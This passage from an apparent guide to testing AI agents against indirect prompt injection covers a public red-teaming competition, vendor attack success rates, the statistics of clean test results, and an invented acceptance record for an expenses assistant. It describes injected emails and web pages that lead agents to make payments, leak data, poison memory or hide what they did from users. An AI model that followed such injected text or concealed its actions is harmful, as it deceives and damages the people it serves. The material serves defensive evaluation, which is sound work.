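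CAISI also examined five attacker tasks individually. The average success rate was 57 percent, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. Downloading and running a malicious program had both a high success rate and severe consequences, which the average did not show. When the testers tried every attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. The 80 percent figure is the more relevant one for a company whose attackers can send 25 emails.

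### A public competition against 13 models

People outside the laboratories can find attacks that a small team would miss. Gray Swan, working with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI companies, organised a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 percent) succeeded. Participants hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

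Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, which makes its low rate less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did well, helped design the scenarios, but so did Amazon and Meta, whose models did worse. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

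An attack usually counted as successful only if it passed two checks. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's answer hid it. For example, an injection might get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its answer was judged to hide the action in about 53 percent of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5 percent. The published rates therefore leave out harmful actions that the agent admitted. A company should count those too, because a payment is just as hard to recover when the agent has mentioned it.

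Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. They reason that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But the average includes many failed drafts, and successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate until the end, so more skilled attackers could probably have done better. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made them more or less vulnerable than the versions people use.

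After the competition, the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, which produced the most useful result for testers. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models in 44 to 81 percent of cases, but those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. If a team collects its attacks on a cheap, weak model and then runs them on a strong one, it may therefore get a perfect score that is almost no evidence that the strong model is secure. Testers should develop their attacks on the strongest model they can use, with the defences switched on.

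Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest against complete commercial agent products, which should show more about the software around the model.

### Current figures from system cards

AI companies publish attack success rates in their models' system cards. A rate means little without the number of tries and the safeguards in use, so the table includes both. All figures for Claude Opus 5 are with extended reasoning on.

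| Model and test | Tries | Extra safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan | Up to 15 | Off | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | Up to 15 | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Off | 0.56% of tries, in 13 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | On | 0.18% of tries, in 4 scenarios |
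| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Off | 0.54% of tries, in 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | On | None |

The first two rows come from different collections of attacks, so they don't reliably rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20 percent in Anthropic's tests and 27 percent in OpenAI's. If the same model can differ that much, the gap between 2.0 and 8.5 percent is hard to interpret, though it does favour Opus 5, which had no extra safeguards.

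OpenAI also gives a much lower figure for GPT-6 Astra. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 0.21 percent of indirect attacks on that model, down from 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so a model may learn to resist GPT-Red better than it resists other attackers. These are rates per attack in OpenAI's test settings and don't give the probability of a breach in actual use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the GPT-5.6 figures.

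Results can also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A company buying a model for screen work therefore can't rely on the coding result.

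### What a clean test can and can't rule out

Suppose the company tries 300 attacks on the assistant and none succeeds. If each try independently has the same chance p of success, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 percent

A system that fails one time in 100 would still pass this test about one time in 20. For a reasonably large number of clean trials n, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials.

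At a success rate of 1 percent, an attacker who sends 100 emails would still have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success, if the tries are independent. The company's clean test does not rule out a rate that high.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. If testers write 30 emails and run each one ten times, they have 300 runs but only 30 attacks, because an email that fails nine times will probably fail the tenth. If 30 independent attacks all fail, testers can rule out only success rates above about 10 percent for attacks of that kind.

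The system cards show this clustering. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attack had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread over about nine scenarios. At the average success rate of 0.54 percent, an attacker would need about 128 tries for an even chance of success. In the vulnerable scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 percent, nine tries would be enough.

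Clustering can also make repeated attacks look less likely to succeed than the formula suggests. In a Gray Swan test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The reported figures were 33.6 and 63 percent, presumably because attacks kept failing in some scenarios however often the attacker tried.

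Testers may sample scenarios evenly, but an attacker looks for the weakest one and keeps attacking it. An attacker can also learn from each failure, so the fiftieth try may be much better than the first. No simple formula accounts for this, so the company should report the result for the worst scenario and the number of different attacks tried, along with the average.

The same caution applies to Opus 5's browser result, which led The Decoder to suggest that the model "may have solved" browser-based injection. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, which would rule out success rates above about 0.23 percent if the attempts were independent. It is safer to count scenarios, and by that measure attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 percent of similar ones. Anthropic also chose the scenarios. The result is still impressive, especially since attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios with the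 safeguards off.

### Low rates for the wrong reasons

An agent can fail to carry out an attack because it isn't capable enough. Debenedetti and colleagues found that better models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker models accepted the injected task and then got it wrong. To check for this, testers can give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request from its user. If it fails then too, its failure under attack is no evidence of security, and the next model upgrade may make the same injection dangerous.

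Unusable output can also hide the problem. If an agent produces unusable output in 60 of 100 runs and follows the attacker in 8, the attack success rate is 8 percent across all runs but 20 percent across runs with usable output. Zhan and colleagues report the rate across usable runs for this reason.

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Reporting benign utility alongside that rate exposes the failure, but a defence that scores well by suppressing outside text can still escape notice. Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark, AgentPI, to expose such defences through five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it finds. The ordinary tasks for the expenses assistant should therefore include some that depend on an email's contents, such as quoting the reference number a hotel asks for.

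A leak may not show in the agent's answer, as in the Silent Egress experiment, so testers have to use the recorded tool calls and the firewall's log to determine whether an attack succeeded.

### An acceptance record for the expenses assistant

Suppose the company has rebuilt the assistant with the main limits from earlier sections. Employees approve payments in a signed form, and an ordinary program pays the account in the supplier records. An employee confirms every email to an outsider. The main agent can fetch only 16 fixed web addresses and make at most ten requests a day. The research subagent can open other websites, but it receives only a city and two dates and can return only a price and a currency.

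The results below are invented. In each set of 300 runs, the testers used 60 different attacks five times each and revised them as they learned how the defences worked. They also took the 60 tasks that the outgoing-mail attacks were meant to trigger and gave them as ordinary requests to a copy of the agent without the limits. It completed 54, so lack of skill doesn't explain why no outgoing-mail attack succeeded.

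| Boundary | Test | Result | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail to payments | Emails with false account numbers, inflated amounts and forged approvals, plus 50 direct calls to the payment system | The agent submitted an altered form in 22 of 300 runs; the payment system rejected all 22, and all 50 direct calls | An employee may approve an inflated invoice |
| Mail to outgoing mail | Emails that try to have a fake bank statement sent to a stranger | First round: 3 of 300 runs leaked it, through automatic replies that skipped confirmation. After a fix: 0 of 300 | Employees may confirm messages without reading them |
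| Web pages to web requests | Pages that try to get a fake secret into a web address | The firewall's log shows no request outside the list in 300 runs | The choice of address can still leak up to 40 bits a day |
| Shared documents to memory | A document with a false payment rule, followed by a payment task in a later session | The agent saved the rule in 84 of 300 runs; every note kept its "outside text" label, and no wrong payment followed | The assistant may repeat the rule to an employee who believes it |
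| Research subagent to main agent | Hotel pages with instructions and false prices | Only a price and a currency came back in 300 runs, but 41 prices were false | An employee may rely on a false price |
| One employee's memory to another's | Requests for a colleague's notes | 0 of 300 runs returned any | A later change to the sharing settings could expose them |
| Tool descriptions to main agent | Altered descriptions for 20 approved tools | The harness refused to load all 20 | A tool may have been malicious when the company approved it |
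| Sandbox to network | 40 attempts to reach a forbidden address, half from the sandbox and half from its host | The firewall blocked all 40 | The sandbox or firewall may have an unknown flaw |
| Ordinary work | 200 requests with no attack | The agent completed 174, refused 9 and failed at 17, with no forbidden outcome | Employees may take refused work to a less protected tool |

Even if all 60 attacks on a boundary fail, similar attacks could still succeed about 5 percent of the time. This matters more for outgoing mail, where a person makes the last check, than for payments, where a fixed rule in ordinary code rejected every bad request. The company could reasonably start using the assistant for payments and limit outgoing mail to known suppliers for the first few months. It should also add automatic replies to its map as a sink, since nobody had listed them before the first round, and look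 for other messages that the mail system sends without anyone's approval.
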